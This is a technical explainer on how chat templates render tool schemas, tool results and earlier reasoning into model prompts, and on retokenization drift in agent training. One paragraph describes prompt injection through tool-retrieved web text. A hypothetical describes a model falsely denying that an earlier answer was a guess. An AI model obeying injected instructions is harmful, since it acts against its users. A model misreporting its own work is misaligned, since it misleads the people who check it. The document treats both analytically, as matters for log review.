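Suppose an application offers a tool that looks up the tide. The tool has two parameters, one of which accepts only two values:

```
{"type": "function", "function": {"name": "tide_height",
 "description": "Returns the current tide height at a port.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object", "properties": {
 "port": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the port, e.g. Dover"},
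 "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["metres", "feet"], "default": "metres"}},
 "required": ["port"]}}}
```

Qwen2.5's template prints this JSON almost as it stands, on one line, at the end of the system turn. With names in capitals for the markers and descriptions in round brackets, the turn looks like this:

```
START_OF_TURN system
(the application's system message, or the default one)

# Tools
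(a note that the model may call these functions)
TOOLS_OPEN
{"type": "function", "function": {"name": "tide_height", ...}}
TOOLS_CLOSE
(instructions for writing a call)
END_OF_TURN
```

According to *ChatML vs Harmony*, ChatML prompts usually have XML-style tags around tool definitions and calls. vLLM's *Tool Calling* calls Qwen2.5's version Hermes-style, after a family of models from Nous Research. All the schema's fields remain in the prompt, including ones that give the model little information, such as `"type": "function"`.

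OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a different format, Harmony. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts function schemas in the developer message, which ranks below the system message and above the user's. In the documentation for its Harmony library, OpenAI (2025) renders a weather tool in a notation that resembles the programming language TypeScript. The tide tool, written the same way, becomes:

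```
START developer MESSAGE
# Instructions
(the application's instructions)

# Tools
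## functions
namespace functions {

// Returns the current tide height at a port.
type tide_height = (_: {
// Name of the port, e.g. Dover
port: string,
unit?: "metres" | "feet", // default: metres
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
END
```

A namespace is a named group, so the tool's full name in the prompt is `functions.tide_height`. Most of the schema is still there, in other forms:

| Field in the request | In the Harmony prompt |
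|---|---|
| Tool description | A comment above the tool |
| Parameter description | A comment above the parameter |
| List of allowed values | The values, with a vertical bar between them |
| Default value | A comment after the parameter |
| List of required parameters | A question mark after each optional parameter |
| `"type": "function"` and `"type": "object"` | Nothing |

Adding a tool also adds an instruction to the system turn to send calls to the commentary channel. Harmony's three channels are "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for function calls and "final" for answers to the user.

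The JSON definition has 342 characters and the Harmony one has 172, excluding the fixed text around them. A sample tool call from Hugging Face averages about three characters per token with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which suggests roughly 110 tokens for the JSON version and 55 for the Harmony version. A hundred tools of this size would add about 11,000 tokens to every request in JSON, or 5,500 in Harmony.

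Savings on real tools are usually smaller. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on its open models, compares three formats for tool definitions. On 771,000 training samples with tools, Markdown took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, and XML took 15.2% fewer. Markdown saved up to about 48% on small tools but only about 7% on those over 1,000 tokens, because JSON punctuation makes up less of a long definition. *EffGen* (2026), a paper on a framework for running agents on small models, reports that writing tool configurations in YAML, an indentation-based format, saves 28–34% of tokens with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer.

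### Definitions that arrive incomplete or not at all

A renderer that rewrites the schema can lose part of it. Early versions of the K2 Team's compact formats omitted some fields that a schema defined in one place and referred to from another. For an airline-reservation tool, the prompt therefore mentioned passengers without listing the fields a passenger record needed. The model sometimes supplied `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and the tool rejected the call.

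A reader who had the full schema and the failed call would probably blame the model, because the request contained the right field name. After the K2 Team fixed the renderer, the model's single-turn accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling, rose from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation run. Both scores are averages over six combinations of definition format and call format.

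In other cases the prompt omits the whole tool definition. vllm-mlx, an inference server for Apple computers, skips the gpt-oss template and builds the prompt with OpenAI's Harmony library. Its code in *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render* creates a developer message from the tool schemas only if the request doesn't already contain one, so if an application sends both its own developer message and a list of tools, the code leaves out the tools. The request would include a tide tool and a question about the tide, but the tool would be missing from the prompt the model receives.

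When the code includes a tool, it passes on only the name, description and parameters from the definition. The gpt-oss template moves a logged system message to the developer turn, but this code keeps it in the system turn, where the application's instructions rank higher.

### A call and its result

Suppose the model calls the tide tool for Dover and the tool returns "3.2 metres". In an OpenAI-style log, the call is a structured field of an assistant message, and the result is a separate message with the role "tool". The two formats write them like this:

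| | Qwen2.5 | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Call: where it goes | Assistant turn | Assistant message on the commentary channel, addressed to `functions.tide_height` |
| Call: text | `{"name": "tide_height", "arguments": {"port": "Dover"}}` between two tool-call tokens | `{"port": "Dover"}` |
| Result: where it goes | User turn | Message from `functions.tide_height`, addressed to the assistant, on the commentary channel |
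| Result: text | "3.2 metres" between two tool-response tags | "3.2 metres" |

Harmony puts the function's name in the message header as the recipient, so the body needs only the arguments. Qwen2.5 has no such header and puts the name and the arguments together in the JSON. Templates also differ in how they print arguments that the log stores as a string.

Harmony's header for a tool result includes the name of the function that produced it, but OpenAI-style tool messages usually identify the call only by its ID. vllm-mlx looks up the ID among the earlier calls and copies the function's name. If it finds no match, it writes `functions.unknown`. vllm-mlx also drops any ordinary text in an assistant message that contains a tool call. If the model wrote "I'll check the tide" before calling the tool, that sentence stays in the log but is missing from the next prompt.

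Neither format prints the ID itself. If the model asks for the tide at Dover and at Calais in one turn, and the two results are just "3.2 metres" and "5.1 metres", only their order connects each result to its port. A log with the results in the wrong order would still look correct to a reader who checked the IDs.

Qwen2.5's treatment of results changes the role as well as the wording. Hugging Face shows what the template adds to the prompt for a tool message whose content is "4":

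| Token IDs | Decoded | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 151644, 872, 198 | start-of-turn token, "user", newline | template |
| 27, 14172, 9655, 397 | opening tool-response tag, newline | template |
| 19 | "4" | log |
| 198, 522, 14172, 9655, 29 | newline, closing tool-response tag | template |
| 151645, 198 | end-of-turn token, newline | template |
| 151644, 77091, 198 | start-of-turn token, "assistant", newline | generation prompt |

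The log gives this turn the role "tool", but the prompt labels it with token 872, the same "user" token that introduces a person's question. Only the tags distinguish it from a user message, and in Qwen2.5 the tags are ordinary text. A user who typed the opening tag, a newline, "4", another newline and the closing tag would produce exactly the same tokens, although the log would record that turn's role as "user".

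This matters when someone investigates a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a tool retrieves. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicting instructions by role, with tool messages ranked lowest. Qwen2.5 receives tool results in a user turn, but a reviewer who sees it obey an instruction from a web page might conclude from the log that it gave a tool message the authority of a user. Qwen2.5 may well have learned in training to treat text inside the tags around tool results differently, but the log can't settle whether it did. Experiments that compare how models respond to "tool" and "user" text have the same problem, since on Qwen2.5 both conditions use the user marker.

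### Settings that restrict the output

Some tool settings limit which tokens the model may generate without changing the prompt. The most common is `tool_choice`. In vLLM, "auto" makes tool calls optional, "required" forces at least one, naming a function forces a call to that function, and "none" prevents tool calls.

When the tool choice is "required" or a named function, vLLM uses constrained decoding. The server turns the tool's schema into rules for what may come next, given how much of the call the model has written. At each step it excludes any token that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. Once the model has written `"unit": ` in a call to the tide tool, it can only complete the value as "metres" or "feet". If the user had asked for fathoms, the log might show a valid request for feet, with no sign that the schema had prevented the model from writing "fathoms".

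| Setting in vLLM | Effect on the prompt | Effect on generation |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Adds the definitions, if the template supports tools | None by itself |
| "auto" | None | None, unless a tool sets `strict` to true |
| "required" | None | At least one call, with arguments that fit the schema |
| A named function | None | A call to that function, with arguments that fit the schema |
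| "none" | None by default | No tool calls |

vLLM keeps the definitions in the prompt even when the setting is "none", so the model still reads about tools it can't use. An operator can remove them by starting the server with `--exclude-tools-when-tool-choice-none`.

A call made under "required" is poor evidence that the model judged a tool necessary, because the model didn't have the option of answering in text, as it does under "auto". The messages look the same in both cases, so a reader needs the request settings to tell them apart. According to vLLM, the constraint guarantees that software can parse the call, but not that the call is a good one.

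Constrained decoding can hide a rendering error too. With the K2 Team's faulty renderer, a decoder that enforced the full schema would have made the model write `dob`, a field name that was missing from the prompt. The validation errors that exposed the bug would have disappeared, but the model would still have had to guess what the field meant.

Forced tool choice could also work another way. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, reproduced in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, says that a message's recipient can be generated by the model or set by `tool_choice`. A server could set it by writing the recipient into the start of the assistant's message and letting the model continue from there. The forced choice would then be in the prompt, as part of a longer generation prompt.

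A template can also add instructions when a request includes tools. vLLM supplies two templates for Mistral's 7B model in the Transformers format. One closely follows the official template but handles tool-call IDs differently. The other adds a system prompt about tool use whenever the request includes tools, which, according to vLLM, makes parallel calls much more reliable. The operator picks one when starting the server.

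### Does the format change how well models use tools?

Tool formats are hard to test because many interfaces don't let the tester choose the format. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two modes in BFCL. In one, the tester writes the tool definitions into the prompt as text and parses the model's raw reply. In the other, the tester sends the definitions in the request's tools field, and the inference server writes them into the prompt and parses the reply. Unless the mode is reported with a BFCL score, readers can't tell whether the tester or the server wrote the tool prompt.

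The largest reported improvement comes from *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025), though its comparison changed several things at once. The paper compared the tool calling built into models' interfaces with a prompt that listed the tools in plain language and asked for a YES or NO on each. Across 6,400 trials on ten models, in customer-service and mental-health scenarios, accuracy was 69.1% with the built-in tool calling and 87.5% with the plain-language prompt, while average token use fell from 1,319 to 905 per trial. Accuracy rose by 26.1 percentage points for open-weight models and 10.6 for closed ones.

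The tool descriptions were the same in both conditions, but the new method also changed the output format, told the model to think first and moved the choice of tools into a separate step. None of the tools had parameters, which are the main thing a schema describes. In the baseline, each host rendered the definitions and parsed the calls with code that the experimenters didn't control. Kimi K2 improved by more than 50 points. The model may read plain language far better than schemas, or the host may have handled its tool calls badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

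In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) came closer to isolating the format the model reads. They tested two compact alternatives to JSON on four benchmarks, with five configurations of open-weight models. TOON replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and table rows. TRON defines a repeated structure once and refers back to it. In the first experiment, the model read definitions and results in the new format but still wrote its calls in JSON.

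Averaged over the four benchmarks, the change in accuracy with TRON ranged from a gain of 3 points for Mistral-Small-24B to a loss of 14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off. TOON lowered average accuracy by up to 9 points. Some changes on individual benchmarks were larger. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% with JSON to 53% with TOON on one part of BFCL, but on another benchmark, MCPToolBenchPP, it rose by 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Reasoning may help a model cope with an unfamiliar format, since Qwen3-32B did about as well with TOON as with JSON when reasoning was turned on.

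The experiment changed tool definitions and results together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the definitions. TRON cut total tokens by up to 27% for one model, but raised them by up to 21% on BFCL tasks with only a few tools, where its opening definitions took more space than they saved.

Results were worse in the second experiment, where the models also had to write their own calls in TOON or TRON. On BFCL tasks that require several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and format. When a call didn't parse, the agent had to try again, and on some configurations of Qwen3-32B these retries raised total token use 8–11% above the JSON baseline. Kutschka and Geiger attribute the failures to the models having seen tool calls mostly as JSON in training.

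*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) also suggests that models can make syntax errors when they write calls in YAML. Llama 3.1 scored 0.598 for correct syntax with JSON definitions and YAML calls, and 0.525 with YAML for both. Mistral-Small scored 0.986 with JSON for both. EffGen's use of YAML saves tokens, but it risks syntax errors if the model also has to write YAML.

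The position of a tool's definition can matter as much as its notation. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called an available tool in tasks about graphs and molecules. For each of three models, moving the tool's description into the system turn changed the highest call rate across prompt wordings by 24 to 51 percentage points. Qwen3-8B then called the tool in every molecule task, whatever the wording. Call rates don't measure how well a model uses a tool. A template sets the position of the definitions when it puts them in the system turn, the developer turn or somewhere else.

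The wording of the tool's description also affected how often models called it. Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of graph tasks under three versions of the description. Instructions about the answer's format could have an even larger effect. Qwen2.5-72B's call rate varied by 99 percentage points across different wordings of the graph prompt, but the variation disappeared when every wording ended with the same sentence.

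## Earlier turns that the template removes or changes

Each new request normally includes the whole conversation, because the model's input has to contain everything the model should take into account. The template renders all of it again from the first message. Many templates treat the last turn differently from the others, so a turn's text in the prompt can change when another message arrives, even though the logged message stays the same.

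### Testing whether old turns stay the same

A template is prefix-preserving if adding a message extends the earlier token sequence without changing any of it. To test this, render the conversation without the new message and then with it, and check that the second result begins with the first:

```
before = render(messages)
after  = render(messages + [new_message])
after[:len(before)] == before
```

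The first rendering should leave out the generation prompt. Otherwise it ends with the opening of an assistant turn, and the comparison fails whenever the new message isn't from the assistant. The test needs only the template and the tokenizer, so it runs in milliseconds.

Many inference servers benefit from this property because they save their computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it if the next prompt begins with the same tokens. If something near the start changes, the server has to redo everything after it. Training programs benefit too, because they can process an agent's whole run as one sequence. In Prime Intellect's example of a five-turn run where every new turn breaks the prefix, the trainer has to process prefixes of one, two, three, four and five turns, which is 15 turns' worth of computation instead of five.

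Qwen3's template fails the test in an easily overlooked way. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, a user asks what 2 × 3 is, and the assistant's message contains a call to a `multiply` tool and nothing else. The tool then returns 6. The assistant's turn appears in the prompt in two forms:

| Last message in the list | The assistant's turn |
|---|---|
| The tool call | Start of turn, empty thinking block, call to `multiply`, end of turn |
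| The tool's result | Start of turn, call to `multiply`, end of turn |

Adding the result deletes the empty thinking block from the turn before it. This line of the template is responsible:

`{%- if loop.last or (not loop.last and reasoning_content) %}`

In Jinja, `loop.last` is true only for the final item in a list. The template writes a thinking block if the message is the last one or contains reasoning. This message contains no reasoning, so the template omits its block once another message follows. Hugging Face fixes this by changing the line to `{%- if true %}`, which writes the block whether or not the message is last.

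Hugging Face's training method finds the tokens for a tool result by subtracting the shorter rendering from the longer one. When the block is missing from the longer rendering, the cut falls too late by the length of the block, and the tool result loses its first few tokens, including the one that opens its turn.

The same condition affects ordinary use with reasoning turned off. Qwen3's template then puts an empty thinking block in the generation prompt, so the model writes its tool call after that block. The next prompt includes the call but not the block. Hugging Face sees no downside to applying the fix in ordinary use.

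In May 2026, Hugging Face ran the test on 19 model families. Eighteen passed, including Llama 4, Gemma 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.6, and only the original Qwen3 failed. But the test covers only a tool result that follows a tool call, because the training method requires nothing more. The assistant message in the test has no reasoning, so the test can't detect a template that deletes reasoning when a tool result arrives. The test also never adds a user message, and many templates delete the most when one is added.

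Hugging Face's library documentation describes a prefix-preserving template more broadly, as one that renders earlier messages identically whatever follows them. A template can pass the test without meeting that description. vinayvobbili gives an example in *Three Chat Template Patterns That Silently Kill Your Prompt Cache*, a template that puts a special marker on the latest user message. When the user writes again, the marker moves from the old message to the new one.

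### Templates that delete earlier reasoning

According to *No Token Left Behind*, an LMSYS article about training agents, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop any assistant reasoning that comes before the last user message. They keep any reasoning after that message, so during a chain of tool calls the model still receives its reasoning for the earlier calls.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent makes twenty tool calls and reasons before each one. When it writes its final answer, the prompt contains all of that reasoning. If the user then types "Now update the changelog", the next prompt contains the twenty calls and their results but none of the reasoning.

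The harness can move this boundary unintentionally. Terminus-2, a harness for agents that work in a terminal, sends the terminal's output back as user messages. Other harnesses send a user message such as "Parse failed" when they can't parse a tool call. Each of these messages counts as the last user message, so the template deletes all the reasoning before it. A model that uses one of these templates therefore loses its earlier reasoning after every command in Terminus-2, but would keep it until the user writes again if the harness labeled the same output "tool".

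Some templates let the caller choose whether to keep earlier reasoning. The templates for Z.ai's GLM models have a `clear_thinking` option, and the GLM-4.7 model card reproduced by NVIDIA recommends setting it to false for agent tasks. A community template for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, *buun-Qwen3.6-chat_template*, has a `preserve_thinking` option that is off by default. Other models have a fixed rule that depends on the type of conversation. For example, DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning only when tools are involved, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

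### Rules at the model providers

When a company hosts the model, its interface determines what happens to earlier reasoning, and the rules vary by model and sometimes by web address. The table below combines the current rules from Anthropic's *Thinking*, Z.ai's *Thinking Mode* and *Control Reasoning* by FriendliAI, an independent host. The last row comes from the *ReasoningContext* documentation of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models.

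| Model and interface | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept | `clear_thinking_20251015` |
| Older Claude models | Dropped when the user writes again | `clear_thinking_20251015` |
| GLM-5.4 and later, Z.ai | Kept | `clear_thinking` |
| Earlier GLM models, Z.ai's Coding Plan | Kept | `clear_thinking` |
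| Earlier GLM models, Z.ai's standard interface | Dropped | `clear_thinking` |
| GLM-5.2, FriendliAI | Dropped | `clear_thinking` |
| GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI | Depends on the model | `all_turns` or `current_turn` |

A developer can send the same GLM-5.2 conversation to Z.ai's two interfaces and get answers based on different prompts. With either interface, the model receives its earlier reasoning only if the application sends it back unmodified.

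*Understanding the context window*, an earlier Anthropic guide, describes a simpler default, in which the interface automatically strips previous thinking and the model doesn't receive it in later turns. This is still true of the older Claude models, so a developer who moved an application from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would also have changed what happens to old reasoning.

The `keep` value in the `clear_thinking_20251015` setting determines how many recent assistant turns retain their thinking. If a request includes the setting but omits `keep`, the value defaults to 1, even on models that would otherwise keep all thinking, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. The server clears the older thinking, but Anthropic tells developers to keep storing the full, unmodified history, so the log includes thinking that the model doesn't receive.

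Claude's interface can also drop reasoning when a conversation switches models. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's thinking, so if a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, the interface leaves out that thinking and returns no error. If the conversation moves back, Fable receives its old thinking again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notes that a router or an automatic fallback after a refusal can switch models without the application's code requesting it.

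With newer Claude models, the interface also checks for a kind of prefix preservation in the messages themselves. If an application edits the system message, the tools or an earlier message, the thinking after that point fails the check. The interface then rejects the request or drops the affected thinking, depending on a setting. Whether the check applies can depend on the account. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic applies it only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

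For OpenAI's models, sending reasoning back doesn't guarantee that the model receives it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* tells developers who manage their own history to include the reasoning items. But a forum post, *Responses API Context Management*, quotes earlier OpenAI guidance that items from older turns "aren't shown to the model, even if developers send them". A setting for GPT-5.6 and later now lets developers choose whether the model receives these items. One of its values, `auto`, follows the model's default, so a record that contains only `auto` isn't enough to determine whether the model received them.

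The available accounts of Google and DeepSeek are second-hand. In a question on Google's forum, *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio*, a user quotes Gemini documentation as saying that the model has no access to its thoughts from previous turns. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini returns encrypted "thought signatures" and doesn't validate those from old turns, and that DeepSeek advises developers to discard old reasoning, which its interface ignores. Within a chain of tool calls, however, applications must return the reasoning exactly as they received it, according to *Interleaved Thinking* by SiliconFlow, a company that hosts DeepSeek V3.2.

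### Reasons to drop it and reasons to keep it

Templates drop old reasoning mainly because of its length. A model may write far more reasoning than answer, and keeping it all would use up the limited context window. Prime Intellect says deletion used to be a sensible default for this reason.

Another reason to remove reasoning from earlier turns is to match the model's training data. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that many datasets of multi-turn tool use leave out the intermediate reasoning. If the template kept the reasoning, a model trained on such conversations would receive input unlike its training data.

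Old reasoning can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gave models mathematics problems in instalments, which lowers their scores compared with giving the whole problem at once. Removing the models' earlier responses recovered part of the loss. In one case, flawed reasoning that carried over several rounds led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible. The experiment removed whole responses, though, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

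The case for keeping reasoning is strongest for agents. Tool calls show what the agent did, but the reasoning is often the only record of why it did it, what it had ruled out and what it planned to do next. Keeping the reasoning also leaves the start of the prompt unchanged, so the server can reuse its saved computation. The longer prompt may then take less computation to process than a shorter one that changes every turn.

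### What happens to performance

In one developer's own tests, keeping the reasoning raised scores on all five benchmarks. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company behind the MiniMax-M2 model, compared runs that kept the reasoning from earlier rounds with runs that discarded it:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
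| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

A template like Qwen3's would probably lower scores by less than these figures. In most software repair and web search tasks, the user writes once and the agent then works alone, so a template that deletes reasoning before the last user message would delete nothing. For the scores to differ on those tasks, the runs must have lost reasoning between tool calls, which most of the rules above keep.

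Li and colleagues tested the more common rule. They ran eight models on multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, and deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns while keeping it within the current chain of tool calls. Each model had three runs per condition, on 794 tasks or a subset of 200. The percentages of successful sessions were:

| Model | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
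|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Baichuan-M2-32B almost stopped working, and most of the other models barely changed. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since one of the three 32B models lost the most and another lost almost nothing.

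The Qwen3 rows may not show the effect of deleting earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues rendered every request with the model's official template, and Qwen3's template deletes earlier reasoning by itself. Unless they turned that off, Qwen3 received the same prompts whether or not they had deleted its reasoning. When they deleted 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning, its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't need its old reasoning, but identical prompts would also produce similar success rates.

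On the same benchmark, Liu and colleagues did find that keeping the reasoning raised multi-turn scores for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by about 3–5%. This gain is modest, since scores on these tasks can vary by about 3% between random seeds, although each result here is an average over three seeds. The layout of the history had a larger effect. Scores were 6–8% higher when the official template rendered the history as separate turns than when the experimenters pasted it all into one user message.

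Deleting earlier reasoning can change an agent's behaviour even when its success rate stays almost the same. Li and colleagues also tested deleting the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns. With R1-Distill-14B, the share of sessions in which the model made an identical call twice rose from 16.8% to 66.4%. In one such session, it requested the same directory listing 418 times.

Other results suggest that old reasoning matters less if the model does new reasoning at each step. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required tracking a changing state. Agents that reasoned at every turn made few errors even when the software deleted each turn's reasoning before the next. Keeping old reasoning prevented more violations when the agent wasn't currently reasoning than when it was. The difference was 3.5 violations per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and 8.25 for Qwen3.5-9B.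 The estimated benefit of keeping old reasoning was also larger in longer episodes.

In conversations without tools, keeping earlier reasoning may even hurt performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of conversation. With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model scored lower on average in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, and higher in bargaining, where its margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Anthropic says that preserving thinking does not hurt the performance of its own models, which may differ from Qwen3.8-Flash in this respect.

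Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 2026 bug that removed too much earlier thinking from sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A change released on 26 March was meant to clear old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared thinking on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was removed. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The changed prompts also caused cache misses, which probably used up users' allowances faster.

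Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, and fixed it on 10 April. An unrelated change had lowered the default reasoning effort until 7 April, so not every complaint from those weeks was about missing reasoning.

### Reasoning in the log that the model no longer had

Suppose a user asks a model for the population of a small town. At turn 3, the model writes in its reasoning that it doesn't know and will guess, then replies "4,200". At turn 5, the user asks whether that was a guess, and the model answers no. Someone who sees the turn 3 reasoning in the log could reasonably call the second answer a lie.

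With Qwen3's default template, the prompt at turn 5 contains the reply "4,200" but not the reasoning behind it. The model's false account of its earlier answer is a fault, but the prompt didn't include the text that would have contradicted that account. If the template had kept the reasoning, the same log would be much stronger evidence of deception.

A log can also show less than the model received. Many Claude models return thinking blocks with an empty text field by default, and any text they do return is a summary. Each block also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the application sends the block back, the server decrypts that copy and uses it to build the prompt. The model may therefore receive all of its turn 3 reasoning at turn 5, even if the log's thinking field for turn 3 is empty.

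The same rule may not have applied throughout a conversation, either. After a switch from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and back, the reasoning from turn 3 could be missing at turn 5 and present again at turn 7. A harness may also have replaced older messages with a summary. Anthropic's interface reports some of these changes alongside the reply. The `applied_edits` field gives the number of turns whose thinking the server cleared, and `input_transformations` lists thinking blocks that it dropped. Both fields are outside the message, so an application that stores only messages loses them.

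## What is lost between generated tokens and the next prompt

Even when the template keeps a turn, its tokens in the next prompt can differ from the ones the model generated. Most applications store a parsed message rather than the generated token IDs, and the server builds the next prompt from that message. Each conversion can lose information.

### One tool call around the loop

In a sample from Hugging Face, a Qwen2.5 model calls a calculator to work out 2+2. The call goes through these stages:

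| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 21 IDs, beginning 151657, 198, 4913, 606 and ending 95642, 151658, 151645 |
| Text | `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expr": "2+2"}}` between two tool-call tokens, then the end-of-turn token |
| Parsed message | Role "assistant", empty content, and one tool call with the name `calculator` and the argument `expr` |
| Message log | The parsed message, followed by the tool's result, "4" |
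| Next rendered prompt | The call, printed afresh from the name and argument, then the result |
| New tokens | Whatever IDs the tokenizer gives that text |

Here the new IDs for the call should match the old ones, because the model used the same spacing as Qwen2.5's template. Models don't always do that. In an example from LMSYS, a model writes a call with no spaces:

`{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`

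The server parses this into a name and arguments, and on the next turn the template prints them with its own spacing:

`{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`

The second version has four extra spaces and different token IDs, and the model receives it as its own earlier output. You can't tell from the parsed message which version the model generated, because both parse to the same fields.

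### Three sources of change

He and colleagues describe three ways in which the new tokens can stop matching the generated ones.

**Templates don't compose.** Rendering a whole conversation can give a different result from rendering its parts and joining them:

`Template(A + B) ≠ Template(A) + Template(B)`

The next prompt can differ from the tokens the model generated because the template deletes reasoning blocks, which breaks prefix preservation, or because it adds a newline after a finished turn, as Qwen's templates do. According to LMSYS, GLM-4.7 ends its turn by generating the marker that opens the next one, either for a user message or for a tool's output. If the model generates the tool marker and the harness then sends a user message, the next prompt has the user marker in that position instead.

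**Decoding isn't reversible.** If `a` stands for the tokens the model generated, then sometimes

`Tokenize(Decode(a)) ≠ a`

He et al. give the example of a model that writes "having" as two tokens, "h" and "aving". When the server encodes the same word for the next prompt, it gets "hav" and "ing". Byte pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always splits a given string the same way. A model picks one token at a time by probability, so it can produce a different split.

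Prompting can make a model generate tokens that differ from the tokenizer's split of the same text. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test in which several models were told to write "key" immediately followed by "board". They produced two tokens, although "keyboard" has its own token. Without such prompting, between 0 and 5% of tokens differed from the tokenizer's split, depending on the context, and larger models seemed to produce fewer of these differences.

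**Parsers and harnesses rewrite the output.** No general formula predicts these changes, because they depend on the code. In Prime Intellect's example, a model sets the parameter `dry_run` to `false`. The parser stores it as a Python Boolean, and the template prints it as `False`. Software may also drop a parameter that the model left empty or reorder the fields.

Some software also repairs the model's mistakes. Prime Intellect found that the coding agent opencode has a hook that can change a tool name from `Bash` to `bash` before the next model call. Some parsers correct broken JSON. These repairs keep an agent running, but they also remove evidence of the mistakes. A team that searches its message logs for wrong tool names may find none, even if the model generated some. The next prompt also shows the corrected name, so nothing in it would lead the model to stop using the wrong one.

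vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025) uses "retokenization drift" for all of these changes. The term also has a narrower meaning, in which the text stays identical and only the token IDs differ, as with "having". The narrower meaning is the more useful one here, because a change in the text and a change in the split have quite different consequences.

### Why training needs the generated tokens

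Most of the work on drift comes from people who train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from high-scoring attempts more likely and tokens from low-scoring attempts less likely.

If the trainer rebuilds an attempt from messages, it may adjust the probabilities of the wrong tokens. For example, a model that generated "h" and "aving" in a successful attempt would get credit for "hav" and "ing" instead. The change also affects the probabilities of later tokens, because each depends on all the tokens before it. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a terminal agent on attempts with roughly 10,000 generated tokens, and argues that small discrepancies add up over attempts of that length instead of cancelling out.

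Restoring the generated tokens afterwards doesn't always help. Suppose the server did encode "having" as "hav" and "ing" in the second prompt, and the model received those tokens before generating its second reply. Training on the first reply requires "h" and "aving", but training on the second requires "hav" and "ing" as context, so no single sequence works for both. He and colleagues criticise two training frameworks, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, for restoring the original tokens regardless.

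The Agent Lightning framework starts a new training sample wherever the tokens stop matching. In its coding-agent runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt became 2.4 samples. Drift caused some of these splits, but a harness also splits an attempt when it starts subagents or summarises its context.

Splitting an attempt into several samples can also distort the average score for a task, which trainers often use as the baseline for judging each attempt. Suppose one attempt succeeds with a score of 1 and another fails with a score of 0, for an average of 1/2. If drift splits the success into three samples and the trainer averages over samples, the average rises to 3/4. The success then gets half as much credit per sample, and the failure gets a larger penalty, only because re-encoding the text divided a few words into different tokens.

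He and colleagues therefore average over attempts. In their test, this change alone lowered the best validation score from 35.0% to 33.1%. It raised the score to 38.2% when combined with a matching change to how much each attempt counts in the update.

### How often re-encoding changes anything

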